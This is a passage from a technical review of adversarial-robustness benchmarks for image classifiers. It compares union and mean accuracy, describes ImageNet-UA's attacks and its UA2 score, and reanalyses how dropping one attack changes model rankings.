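| PPGD | 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

More visible attacks were not consistently stronger. People noticed ReColorAdv more than three times as often as the L2 attack, yet it caused about half as many errors. The medium attacks were also imperfectly matched in visibility, since people noticed ReColorAdv much more often than the rest. Its small size, which people noticed 14% of the time, would have matched the other medium attacks better.

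The two calibrations give different attack sizes. The ATA values of Kang and colleagues pair L-infinity at 4 with L2 at 600 and JPEG at 0.25. The human study pairs the same L-infinity size with L2 at 1200 and JPEG at 0.125. The same factors of two appear at L-infinity sizes 2 and 8. Switching from equal difficulty to equal visibility therefore doubles the size of the L2 attack and halves that of the JPEG attack, so an L2-trained model looks worse against L2 and better against JPEG.

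Calibration by visibility has the advantage of not depending on how well anyone can train a defence. But it sets a stricter standard than an unforeseen attack needs to meet, because a person may see at once that a photograph has a green tint and still recognise the dog in it.

The study also supports the distance that PAT uses. Across the attacks and sizes, average LPIPS distance measured with AlexNet correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people judged different. LPIPS therefore ranks these attacks much as people do, but an attack designed to exploit errors in LPIPS could still be an exception.

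### Where union scoring came from

Laidlaw and colleagues adopted a measure that earlier work had used for attacks included in training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) defined an average error rate over several perturbation sets and an error rate over their union. They considered the union the more natural measure for security because it corresponds to an adversary who picks the worst type of perturbation for each input.

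They also proved that some pairs of attacks can defeat every classifier on a simple artificial task. The task has two classes, one strong feature that usually indicates the class, and many weak features that each carry a little information. A small L-infinity attack can shift all the weak features at once, while an L1 attack can concentrate its whole allowed change on reversing the strong one. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the first attack but fails under the second, and one that relies on the weak features has the opposite problem. For suitable attack sizes, any classifier's average error over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real images may not behave like this, but the proof shows that the training method isn't always the cause of a low union score.

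Tramèr and Boneh trained networks either on all the attacked versions of each image or only on the one with the highest loss. They tested each network on 1,000 images, using both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. On MNIST, the attacks were L-infinity at 0.3, L2 at 2 and L1 at 10. A network trained only on L2 had a mean accuracy of 46.7% but a union accuracy of 0.4%, because it had almost no resistance to L-infinity. The best jointly trained network had a mean accuracy of 63.4% and a union accuracy of 52.4%.

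The difference between mean and union accuracy was smaller for their best CIFAR-10 network, which had a mean of 64.1% and a union of 61.1% against L-infinity and L1 attacks. With two attacks, the mean equals the union plus half the share of images that the network classifies correctly under exactly one attack, so that share was only about 6%.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained networks directly against the union of L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations. At each iteration of their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), the attack computes one step for each norm and continues from the result with the highest loss. They evaluated networks on 1,000 images with fifteen attacks, most restarted from ten random points, and counted an image as a failure if any attack succeeded.

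On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, MSD had a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for training on all attacked versions and 34.9% for training on the worst version. Averaged over the three norms, MSD's accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 53.8% for training on all versions, a gap of only 1.3 points instead of the 6.4 in union accuracy.

Union accuracy also depends heavily on the test suite. Maini and colleagues tested one MNIST network twice against the same three perturbation sets. Its union accuracy was 58.4% under their full suite and 65.2% under a smaller one without repeated restarts. Adding an attack or a restart can lower union accuracy but never raise it, so figures from different suites are not directly comparable.

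Most of these experiments used the same types of attack for training and testing, so they provide little evidence about robustness to held-out ones. Maini and colleagues did train one version of MSD on MNIST without the L2 attack, and its accuracy under an L2 PGD attack was only 2 points lower than the full version's. This result is encouraging but very limited, because it covers one dataset and the held-out norm behaves much like the two used in training.

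### What stronger L1 attacks did to the figures

Like any accuracy measured with attacks, union accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better search for any one member of the suite can lower it. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) found a weakness in the L1 attacks that both earlier papers had used. Those attacks brought a candidate image back within the L1 limit and then clipped any pixel value outside the valid range from 0 to 1. Suppose the first step leaves a pixel at 1.3. Clipping it to 1 removes 0.3 from the total change, and the attack doesn't use that 0.3 to change other pixels. It therefore never reaches some images that the threat model allows.

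Croce and Hein computed the projection with both limits applied at once. Their attack also changes many pixels per step at first and fewer later. They ran it with two loss functions, added two other attacks to form an L1 version of AutoAttack, and tested published CIFAR-10 models at a limit of 12. The MSD model's accuracy fell from the published 53.0% to 46.5%, and that of the model trained on all attacked versions fell from 54.0% to 46.8%. The accuracy of one L-infinity defence fell from 59.6% to 7.6%.

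The MSD model's published union accuracy of 47.0% is now higher than its L1 accuracy, which is impossible under the upper limit derived above. The new attack broke a further 6.5% of the images. If all of these had previously survived every attack, the union accuracy would fall to 40.5%, and it can now be at most 46.5%. The same reasoning puts the other model between 33.4% and 40.6%. MSD therefore very probably keeps its lead, although its published union accuracy was too high. These ranges are approximate because they assume that the two papers used identical models and test images, and the MSD model's accuracy on unaltered images differs by a percentage point between the papers.

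### Which attacker each score describes

Union accuracy is the appropriate measure when an attacker can try several attacks on each input and use whichever works, as the advertiser with a copy of the ad blocker can. Even if a defence is excellent against four attacks, it fails if the fifth gets the ad through.

Mean accuracy suits a population of attackers who each have one method. If a share wᵢ of the attacked inputs comes from attack i, the expected accuracy is

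$$\sum_i w_i a_i,$$

and the plain mean assumes that all the shares are equal. In practice they depend on which attacks the benchmark's designers happened to include. Adding two close variants of an L2 attack would triple the weight of L2 in the mean but would barely change the union.

However, one extreme attack can largely determine union accuracy. LPA reduces PAT-self's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet-100, so including it would lower that model's union accuracy from 32.5% to 2.4% or less. The L2-trained model would have at most 0.5%, and the 20-point gap between the two would almost disappear. PAT-self's mean accuracy would fall much less, from 46.4% over five attacks to 39.1% over six. The better reason to leave LPA out is that PAT trains on a version of it, which makes it a poor held-out test for PAT. Its visibility is hard to use as a justification, since people noticed it less often than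 the recolouring attack, which the union includes.

Even union accuracy can overstate robustness, because an attacker may combine attacks instead of choosing one. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on both L-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts, then tested them on mixtures of the two, scaling each attack down so that together they stayed within a single limit. Accuracy fell from 83.8% under the union to 62.6% under the mixtures for their best MNIST network, and from 65.7% to 56.0% for a CIFAR-10 network.

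Adding a newly invented attack to the suite cannot raise union accuracy but may reduce it to zero, so the current score is only an upper bound. Average accuracy is a reasonable forecast of accuracy against the new attack only if that attack resembles a random draw from the suite, and people who invent attacks have good reason to look for something different.

A benchmark can avoid choosing one score by publishing several, as MultiRobustBench does with separate average and worst-case leaderboards. The choice of score still matters for current defences. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe a persistent trade-off in which training for L-infinity robustness typically weakens L2 robustness. They try to reduce it by training a separate network for each goal and periodically averaging the networks' weights. When a method gains 10 points under one norm and loses 5 under the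 other, its mean accuracy rises, but its union accuracy may fall if the loss is under the norm where it was already weaker.

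## ImageNet-UA in 2023: nineteen attacks on standard image models

In 2023 Kang and colleagues rewrote their paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as the new first author, and replaced mUAR with a plain average of accuracies. The new benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100, so evaluators can run it directly on the many published models that classify all 1,000. The attacker has full access to the model. A defence must let the attacker compute gradients, and its designers must not use the test attacks.

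### How the attacks work

All nineteen attacks have the form A(x, δ) described earlier, and the paper calls the numbers in δ latent variables. For an attack A at size ε, the perturbation set is

$$S_x^{A,\varepsilon}=\{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\},$$

where p is 2 or infinity, depending on the attack, and PGD searches over δ. Because the limit applies to δ, the evaluator knows exactly which images the attack may produce. The attacks need no separate image-generating network, and most are not much slower than PGD on pixels.

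Wood covers the picture with rings like those in a sawn log. At the medium distortion level it works as follows:

1. A formula assigns each position (u, v) the value sin(√(u² + v²)). The value depends only on the distance from the centre, so positions at the same distance form a ring.
2. The latent variables are inputs to this formula, and changing them changes the pattern of the rings.
3. The program lays the rings over the photograph and passes the result to the classifier.
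4. The attack backpropagates the gradient of the loss through the classifier, the overlay and the sine function to the latent variables.
5. PGD changes the latent variables with a step size of 0.005, in the direction that raises the loss, and keeps each within 0.05 of zero.
6. After 80 rounds, the evaluator checks whether the classifier still gives the right answer.

The benchmark's main score uses Wood and seven other core attacks. JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor come from the earlier version of the paper, while Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel are new. Glitch greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels within each bar. Kaleidoscope lays randomly coloured polygons over the image and optimises their colour and the brightness of their borders. Pixel divides the image into blocks and chooses how strongly to pixelate each one.

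The eleven extra attacks are for tuning defences and for fuller tests. Fog, Blur and a cloudy noise pattern called FBM imitate bad weather or poor photography. Whirlpool and Klotski move parts of the image around. Edge changes pixels only along the outlines of objects, and Prison only within grey bars across the picture. HSV changes colours, Polkadot adds circles, and Texture whitens everything except the outlines. Mix blends in a picture from another class, so a large enough change could alter what the image really shows.

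### The UA2 score

Kang and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as a model's expected accuracy when both the image and the attack come from a random draw:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),A}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^{A}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

The attacker searches for the worst image that attack A allows but doesn't get to choose A. If the eight core attacks are equally likely, the formula reduces to unforeseen adversarial accuracy, or UA2:

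$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f).$$

UA2 is therefore the unweighted mean of a model's accuracy across the attacks. Each attack has low, medium and high distortion sizes, so the score has three versions. UA2 without a qualifier refers to the medium version.

The table lists the sizes for ImageNet. The last two columns, from a study of human raters, show the percentage of images the raters labelled correctly and the percentage they called corrupted or ambiguous.

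| Attack | Norm | Low | Medium | High | Correct | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | L-infinity | 1/255 | 3/255 | 6/255 | 93.4 | 0.6 |
| Elastic | L2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 92.0 | 2.0 |
| Wood | L-infinity | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 91.4 | 1.8 |
| Glitch | L-infinity | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 80.2 | 16.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | L-infinity | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 93.0 | 6.2 |
| Pixel | L2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 92.6 | 1.8 |
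| Snow | L2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| Gabor | L-infinity | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 93.4 | 4.0 |
| None (clean images) | – | – | – | – | 95.4 | 4.2 |

The biggest advantage of UA2 over mUAR is that adding a new attack no longer requires reference models. The attack's inventor only has to choose three sizes and tune the search. Scoring a defence also takes fewer search steps per image: 740 for all eight attacks at the medium level, compared with 7,200 for mUAR, which used 200 steps for each of six attacks at six sizes. UA2 is also easier to interpret, because a score of 20 means that the model classified 20% of the attacked images correctly, averaged over the attacks.

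However, UA2 no longer corrects for differences in difficulty between attacks, which dividing by ATA did. Attacks set to "medium" are not necessarily equally strong either. Going from low to medium triples the limit for JPEG but raises it by only half for Snow.

The headline score also cannot show whether a model's accuracy collapses at a slightly larger attack size, because it uses only one size. Weak models are hard to tell apart because most of their accuracies are close to zero. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an mUAR of 14.0 in the main results of the earlier version, partly because some of the attacks were very mild, but its UA2 is only 1.6. The low and high versions of UA2 help with both problems if researchers report them.

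### Whether people still recognise the images

The human study tested whether the medium attacks leave the true label intact. Raters saw images from 200 ImageNet classes and chose a label from a list, or marked the image as too corrupted to label. Four raters judged each image, and a majority vote decided the answer. The 2021 study asked whether people could see any difference between two images. That question suits this benchmark less well because most of the ImageNet-UA attacks are plainly visible. *Position* notes that most research on unforeseen attacks has dealt with imperceptible changes, although models also need to withstand visible ones such as bad weather.

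Kang and colleagues report that people classified 91.2% of attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones. The eight figures in the table average 90.8%, and including the clean images gives a mean close to the published one. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion that people recognise most of the attacked images.

Glitch is the exception, with only 80.2% correct. Raters seldom gave a Glitch image the wrong label, but they called 16.0% of the images corrupted, compared with 4.2% of clean images. The true label may therefore no longer be visible in roughly one Glitch image in six. Such images do not meet the paper's own definition of an unforeseen attack, and a classifier that fails on them has not necessarily made a mistake that a person would avoid. A fair ceiling for Glitch is therefore closer to 80% than to 95%, which lowers the highest reasonable UA2 by about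 two points. This cannot explain models' low Glitch scores, since the best model in the main results table reached only 23.8%.

The task was easier for the raters than for the classifiers. Raters knew from the instructions that one of the listed labels was correct and that they should avoid the "corrupted" option unless necessary, while an ImageNet classifier must choose among 1,000 classes. The description of the study also does not name the network that the attacks targeted. Most attacks distort images more when they target a strongly defended model, so those images might be harder for people to recognise.

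### Results on standard models

The main results include ResNet-50, the network used in the earlier experiments, and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. They also include ViT and Swin, transformers that process an image as a set of patches. DINOv2 is a large ViT that learned from unlabeled images before researchers fitted a classifier to its output. The table gives accuracy in percent at the medium level. A norm and a size after a model's name mean it was adversarially trained against that attack. The figures date from 2023 and don't cover newer models.

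| Model | Clean | UA2 | Elastic | Gabor | Glitch | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Pixel | Snow | Wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 42.6 | 29.9 | 17.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 39.7 |
| ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.8 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 19.5 | 13.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 47.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity 4/255 | 76.1 | 22.3 | 23.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 30.2 | 47.9 |
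| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 24.3 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| Swin-base | 85.3 | 15.2 | 31.4 | 32.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 6.9 | 4.3 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 5.2 | 15.6 | 23.9 |
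| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 6.1 | 17.9 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 6.3 |

DINOv2 ranks first without adversarial training, but it classified only 27.7% of the attacked images correctly, while people classified more than 90% correctly. Its 1.9-point lead over ViT-base depends on Kaleidoscope. Its score may also be too high, since its L-infinity accuracy fell from 15.3% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack.

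Models with similar averages can differ widely in which attacks they withstand. ConvNeXt-V2-large has a higher UA2 than either adversarially trained ResNet-50, yet its accuracy under JPEG is zero, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is also zero. DINOv2's lowest accuracy is 14.2%, under Snow, so its union accuracy is at most 14.2%. The larger networks without adversarial training do comparatively well against Elastic, while the adversarially trained ViT and ConvNeXt do much better against JPEG and Snow. Models with low accuracy under JPEG usually also have low accuracy under L-infinity attacks, which fits the earlier finding that JPEG behaves much like an Lp attack.

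Kaleidoscope is unusual because random polygons, without any optimisation, cause most of the accuracy loss in some networks. In a side experiment on 1,000 images, Kang and colleagues compared attacks with random latent variables to optimised ones. A ResNet-50 classified 6.3% of images correctly under random Kaleidoscope patterns and 4.3% under optimised ones. Under Snow, its accuracy was 74.8% with random variables and 3.1% with optimised ones. A Swin model with L-infinity training also scored only 10.2% under random Kaleidoscope patterns. For these networks, Kaleidoscope accuracy mainly measures whether they can recognise an object behind coloured shapes. The settings seem to have been milder than in the main benchmark, because the ResNet-50's average accuracy over the optimised attacks was 13.2%, compared with 1.6% in the benchmark.

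The attacks' random starting points have little effect on the scores. Over five seeds, UA2 had a standard deviation of 0.1 points for the plain ResNet-50 and 0.04 points for the L2-trained one. These figures don't measure how much the scores would vary with a different suite of attacks or a second training run.

### Which norm, which network and how much scale

Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training, as they did in the earlier version. The fairest comparison is between ResNet-50s with similar clean accuracy. Training against L2 at size 3 gave 62.8% clean accuracy and a UA2 of 12.2, while training against L-infinity at 4/255 gave 63.9% and 7.9. At the largest training sizes, L2 training has a UA2 of 13.9 and L-infinity training 10.0, but the JPEG attack alone accounts for that gap.

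The choice of network made a larger difference. Of the models trained against L-infinity at 4/255, ViT-base has a UA2 of 25.8 and ResNet-50 has 7.9. A ranking of training methods is therefore only meaningful when the networks are comparable. These two models also differ in size and training recipe, so the comparison doesn't show that transformers are inherently more robust.

Progress in ordinary image recognition has also raised UA2. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from the first version of ConvNeXt in its self-supervised pretraining, in which the network first learns from unlabelled images, and in a new normalisation layer. Kang and colleagues compared the two versions at three sizes, measured in millions of adjustable parameters:

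| Parameters (millions) | UA2, version 1 | UA2, version 2 | Clean, version 1 | Clean, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 28 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| 89 | 9.7 | 14.9 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| 198 | 10.6 | 19.1 | 84.3 | 85.8 |

ConvNeXt-V2 scored 5 to 8 points higher than its predecessor on UA2, but no more than 1.5 points higher on clean accuracy. Within version 2, a sevenfold increase in parameters roughly doubled the UA2 score. Returns diminished with size, however, and the still larger ConvNeXt-V2-huge reached only 17.7.

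Training on altered copies of images had mixed effects. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised the UA2 of a ResNet-50 from 1.6 to 6.1. AugMix, which had raised mUAR by 10 points in the earlier study, raised UA2 only to 3.5. This may be because UA2 has no very mild attacks, so small improvements in robustness barely change the score.

### Methods designed to generalise

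Most tests of specialised defences used smaller datasets. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues combined L-infinity training with PixMix, an augmentation method that mixes training photographs with patterned pictures. Adding PixMix raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1 for training at 4/255, and from 41.4 to 47.4 at 8/255. Clean accuracy also rose by 2 to 3 points in both cases, which is unusual for a method that increases robustness. PixMix alone scored 15.0, although on a different network, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

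Another defence, Meta Noise Generation, trains a second network to produce useful perturbations and was originally meant for robustness to several Lp attacks. It scored 51.1 on CIFAR-10. The paper compares this with 21.4 for what it calls the best Lp baseline, but its own results include an L-infinity model at 39.8 and an L2 model at 45.8. The 21.4 is also hard to interpret, because the network was supposedly trained against L2 attacks of size 2, yet its clean accuracy is 95.5%, far above the 82.3% of the network trained at size 1. Ordinary L-infinity training on a dataset a thousand times larger, filled with generated images, reached 51.5, so the evidence doesn't show that Meta Noise Generation generalises better than Lp training with more data.

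Perceptual adversarial training was designed for unseen attacks, but its advantage also shrank on the new suite. On ImageNet-100 it had a UA2 of 26.2, compared with 25.0 for the best L2-trained network in the same table. The main text gives 22.6 for the best Lp baseline, which would make the gain 3.6 points instead of 1.2. In the 2021 tests, the method had beaten L2 training by about 7 points on average over five attacks. A different baseline may explain part of the change, since the L2 network in the 2023 comparison was trained at size 4800, four times the size of the L2 attack in the 2021 tests. Adding variation regularisation, which penalises differences between the network's internal features for altered versions of an image, raised the perceptual method's UA2 to 29.5 but lowered its clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

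The core attacks have remained in use. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) ran all eight at medium size on CIFAR-10, together with L2, L-infinity, a warping attack and a recolouring attack. They trained their networks against either L2 or L-infinity, in some cases with an added penalty. Most of the penalties are for differences between the network's raw class scores for an altered image and those for the original.

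Over the eight core attacks, the networks without a penalty averaged 49.6% accuracy after L2 training and 51.4% after L-infinity training. L2 training was therefore not the better baseline here, although the sizes differed from those of 2023. The penalties added 1.5 to 2.9 points to the L2 average and changed the L-infinity average by less than one point. Over all twelve attacks the gains were larger, about 5 points for L2 training, mostly because accuracy under warping and recolouring rose sharply.

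Dai and colleagues also measured union accuracy, which the 2023 benchmark leaves out. It is the share of images that a network classifies correctly no matter which of the twelve attacks is used. Without a penalty, union accuracy was 0.1% for the L2-trained network and 1.3% for the L-infinity-trained one. The most effective penalty, which uses random noise, raised these figures to 6.2% and 8.4%. With that penalty, both networks classified at least 22% of images correctly under each attack on its own, so different attacks must cause errors on different images.

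## How one added attack changes the ranking

UA2 is a plain mean over eight attacks, so the choice of attacks can decide which model comes first. Removing each attack in turn and ranking the models again tests this. The recalculated scores below are derived from the accuracies, rounded to one decimal place, that Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues give for ten models in the 2023 ImageNet-UA paper. The recalculated scores themselves are not published results.

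### Removing one attack at a time

DINOv2's eight accuracies add up to 221.8, and those of the L-infinity-trained ViT-base to 206.5. Dividing by eight gives 27.7 and 25.8. (The paper prints 27.2 for DINOv2 in another table, but the eight accuracies support 27.7.) Without Kaleidoscope, the order reverses:

$$\text{DINOv2: } \frac{221.8-46.2}{7}=25.1,\qquad \text{ViT-base: } \frac{206.5-8.1}{7}=28.3.$$

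The other notable case is the comparison between L2 and L-infinity training on ResNet-50. With all eight attacks, the sums are 111.1 and 79.7, which give scores of 13.9 and 10.0. Without JPEG, the lead of L2 training disappears:

$$\text{L2: } \frac{111.1-39.7}{7}=10.2,\qquad \text{L-infinity: } \frac{79.7-6.9}{7}=10.4.$$

The table shows what happens to these four models when each attack is left out. The last two columns cover all ten models, which form 45 pairs. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that change order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

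| Attack removed | DINOv2 | ViT-base, L-infinity | ResNet-50, L2 | ResNet-50, L-infinity | Pairs that swap | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 25.8 | 13.9 | 10.0 | – | – |
| JPEG | 29.6 | 22.0 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Elastic | 25.6 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Wood | 26.0 | 22.8 | 13.1 | 8.0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Glitch | 29.2 | 27.5 | 14.1 | 9.3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Kaleidoscope | 25.1 | 28.3 | 15.8 | 11.3 | 2 | 0.91 |
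| Pixel | 29.2 | 27.8 | 14.5 | 10.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Snow | 29.7 | 25.6 | 13.7 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Gabor | 27.4 | 26.7 | 15.5 | 11.2 | 1 | 0.96 |

DINOv2 also loses first place without Elastic, though only by 0.1 points. Without Kaleidoscope it drops to third, because the L-infinity-trained ConvNeXt-base also passes it, by 0.1 points. Rounding could explain ConvNeXt-base's move past DINOv2 and one of the three swaps in the Elastic row. The reversal between DINOv2 and ViT-base without Kaleidoscope is more than 3 points, which is far too large for rounding to explain.

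The overall order is still fairly stable. No removal changes the order of more than 3 of the 45 pairs, and the plain ResNet-50 is always last. But the changes affect two of the comparisons readers care about most, which model ranks first and which norm to use for adversarial training.

### When one attack is enough for a swap

Suppose one model leads another by an average of d points over n attacks, and an evaluator adds an attack on which its lead is g. A negative g means that the second model does better on the new attack. The new average lead is

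$$d' = \frac{n\,d+g}{n+1}.$$

The new attack therefore contributes g/(n + 1) to the difference between the means. The second model overtakes the first when its advantage on the new attack is larger than n·d, the first model's total lead. Similarly, removing an attack puts the leader behind if its advantage on that attack is larger than its total lead across the full suite.

DINOv2's total is 15.3 points higher than ViT-base's (221.8 vs. 206.5). It leads by 38.1 points on Kaleidoscope and 16.3 on Elastic, so removing either attack puts ViT-base ahead. Removing any other single attack does not, because DINOv2's next largest lead is 10.4 points, on Gabor. The L2-trained ResNet-50 leads the other ResNet-50 by 31.4 points in total and by 32.8 on JPEG, so it trails by 1.4 points on the other seven attacks combined.

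The rule also applies to attacks that nobody has written yet. ViT-base would move ahead of DINOv2 if it scored more than 15.3 points higher on a ninth attack. It already scores 38.3 points higher on JPEG. If both models had the same accuracies on the ninth attack as on JPEG, ViT-base would lead by 28.8 to 26.2.

An attack on which every model scores zero lowers all the means in the same proportion, so it cannot change the order. Although the formula weights attacks equally, an attack's influence on the ranking therefore depends on how widely the models' accuracies under it are spread. Across the ten models, accuracy ranges from 0 to 52.6% under JPEG and from 0 to 46.2% under Kaleidoscope, but only from 0.3% to 17.2% under Pixel. Pixel and Glitch, which have the narrowest ranges, are the two attacks whose removal changes no ranks.

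A lead can also be too large for any one added attack to reverse. Accuracies on that attack can differ by at most 100 points, so an average lead of more than 100/n points over n attacks will survive. For eight attacks, that is 12.5 points. Whether a smaller lead survives depends on the added attack.

### A suspiciously low JPEG score

The comparison between L2 and L-infinity training depends heavily on one number, the 6.9% accuracy of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 under JPEG. Other L-infinity models score much higher, with 52.6% for ViT-base, 39.0% for ConvNeXt-base, and 42% for a small Swin model in a side experiment on 1,000 images.

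The figure is consistent with the average printed in its row, since the eight accuracies average 9.96 and the paper prints 10. This rules out a misprint made after the averaging, but not a fault in the attack run itself. The code repository that Kang and colleagues published for the 2019 version can't be used to check for such a fault, because its calibration results are for networks trained on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10.

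Other evidence suggests that the low value is real. In the 2021 perceptual tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, an L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 had 10.8% accuracy under a JPEG attack, compared with 56.6% for an L2-trained one. The results for the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 in the 2023 paper also support a low value. Its UA2 of 7.9 means its eight accuracies total about 63. If its JPEG accuracy were 39%, the other seven would average only 3.5%, about a third of the 10.4% that the network trained at 8/255 reaches on them. The three comparison models also differ from the ResNet-50 in architecture and training size, so they are a weak guide to its expected accuracy.

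If the figure is wrong, the advantage of L2 training shrinks or disappears. The L-infinity ResNet-50 would match the L2 network if its JPEG accuracy were 38.3%. The ratio of accuracy under JPEG to accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 4/255 gives a rough estimate of a more typical value. This ratio is between 0.67 and 0.92 for the three comparison models and 0.18 for the ResNet-50. A ratio in the comparison models' range would give the ResNet-50 a JPEG accuracy of 26 to 36% and reduce the lead of L2 training from 3.9 points to between 0.3 and 1.5. Rerunning one attack on one network would settle the question and take little compute.

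The two networks do about equally well, on average, against the other seven attacks. So even if the 6.9 is correct, the result supports a narrower claim than the paper's general recommendation of L2 training.

### Other ways of combining the results

Replacing the mean with another summary changes which comparisons are fragile. The table applies the mean and three other summaries to the same accuracies. The second summary divides each accuracy by the best that any of the ten models reached on that attack, then averages the resulting percentages. The third ranks the ten models separately on each attack and averages the ranks, so lower is better. The fourth is worst-attack accuracy. The first number in each cell is for DINOv2 or the L2-trained ResNet-50.

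| Summary | DINOv2 and ViT-base, all attacks | Same, without Kaleidoscope | ResNet-50 with L2 and L-infinity, all attacks | Same, without JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 27.7, 25.8 | 25.1, 28.3 | 13.9, 10.0 | 10.2, 10.4 |
| Share of best model | 78.1, 69.5 | 75.0, 76.9 | 38.9, 29.8 | 33.6, 32.2 |
| Average rank | 2.50, 3.50 | 2.71, 3.43 | 6.31, 6.63 | 6.93, 6.86 |
| Minimum | 14.2, 8.1 | 14.2, 11.9 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

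Dividing by the best model's score on each attack gives hard attacks such as Pixel more influence, but DINOv2 still loses its lead without Kaleidoscope. Removing an attack can also change the ranking under the older mUAR score, which divides by ATA. In Kang and colleagues' 2019 experiments, the small network SqueezeNet had an mUAR of 12.8, below ResNet-50 at 13.2 and the larger ResNeXt-101 at 13.4. Without L1, the means over the remaining five attacks are 12.4, 11.9 and 12.0, so SqueezeNet ranks first. The differences are small, but they show that the ranking can depend on a single attack even when the scores are normalised.

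DINOv2's first place is more stable under average rank. Its 38-point lead over ViT-base on Kaleidoscope counts as only three places, and it stays first whichever single attack is removed. But ranks also discard the size of a lead, so DINOv2's 0.1-point lead over ConvNeXt-V2-huge on Elastic counts as a full place. Removing JPEG still swaps the two ResNet-50s, because the L2-trained model is three places ahead on that attack and only 2.5 places ahead in total.

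Another weakness of average rank, which the mean does not share, is that the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Each ResNet-50 beats the other on four attacks, so they tie head to head. If ViT-base is the only other model, the L-infinity network comes out ahead because its ranks add up to 19, lower than the L2 network's 20. If Swin-base replaces ViT-base, the L2 network comes out ahead, with 17 against 18.

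Adding or removing an attack changes a model's minimum only if that attack is the model's worst. DINOv2 has the highest minimum whichever attack is removed. Removing Kaleidoscope swaps the two ResNet-50s, whose minimums rise from 0.3 and 0.7 to 2.5 and 1.2, though all four values are close to total failure. However large the leader's margin, one added attack can reduce its minimum to zero. Even with a fixed set of attacks, the mean and the minimum often favour different models. In MultiRobustBench, for example, different models lead on average and worst-case performance.

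### Diversity costs stability

Benchmarks in other parts of machine learning have the same problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Cardinal benchmarks average the scores, as UA2 does, and ordinal benchmarks combine rankings.

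For ordinal benchmarks, they adapt Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting. No rule for combining rankings can meet all of the following conditions once there are at least three models and three tasks:

- No single task dictates the result.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
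- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.

Average rank violates the third condition, as the ResNet-50s show. The theorem does not cover cardinal benchmarks, but averaging scores requires assuming that a point of accuracy is worth the same on every task.

Zhang and Hardt measured how unstable cardinal benchmarks are by replacing some of the correct labels in a task with random ones. This leaves the expected order of the models on that task unchanged but shrinks the differences between them. If a share α of the labels survives, a model's score on the task becomes

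$$\alpha s+(1-\alpha)p,$$

where s is its original score and p is the score on randomly labelled examples, which is the same for every model. The noise therefore acts like a lower weight for the task. At α = 0, it has the same effect on the ranking as removing the task, so the drop-one test is an extreme case of theirs.

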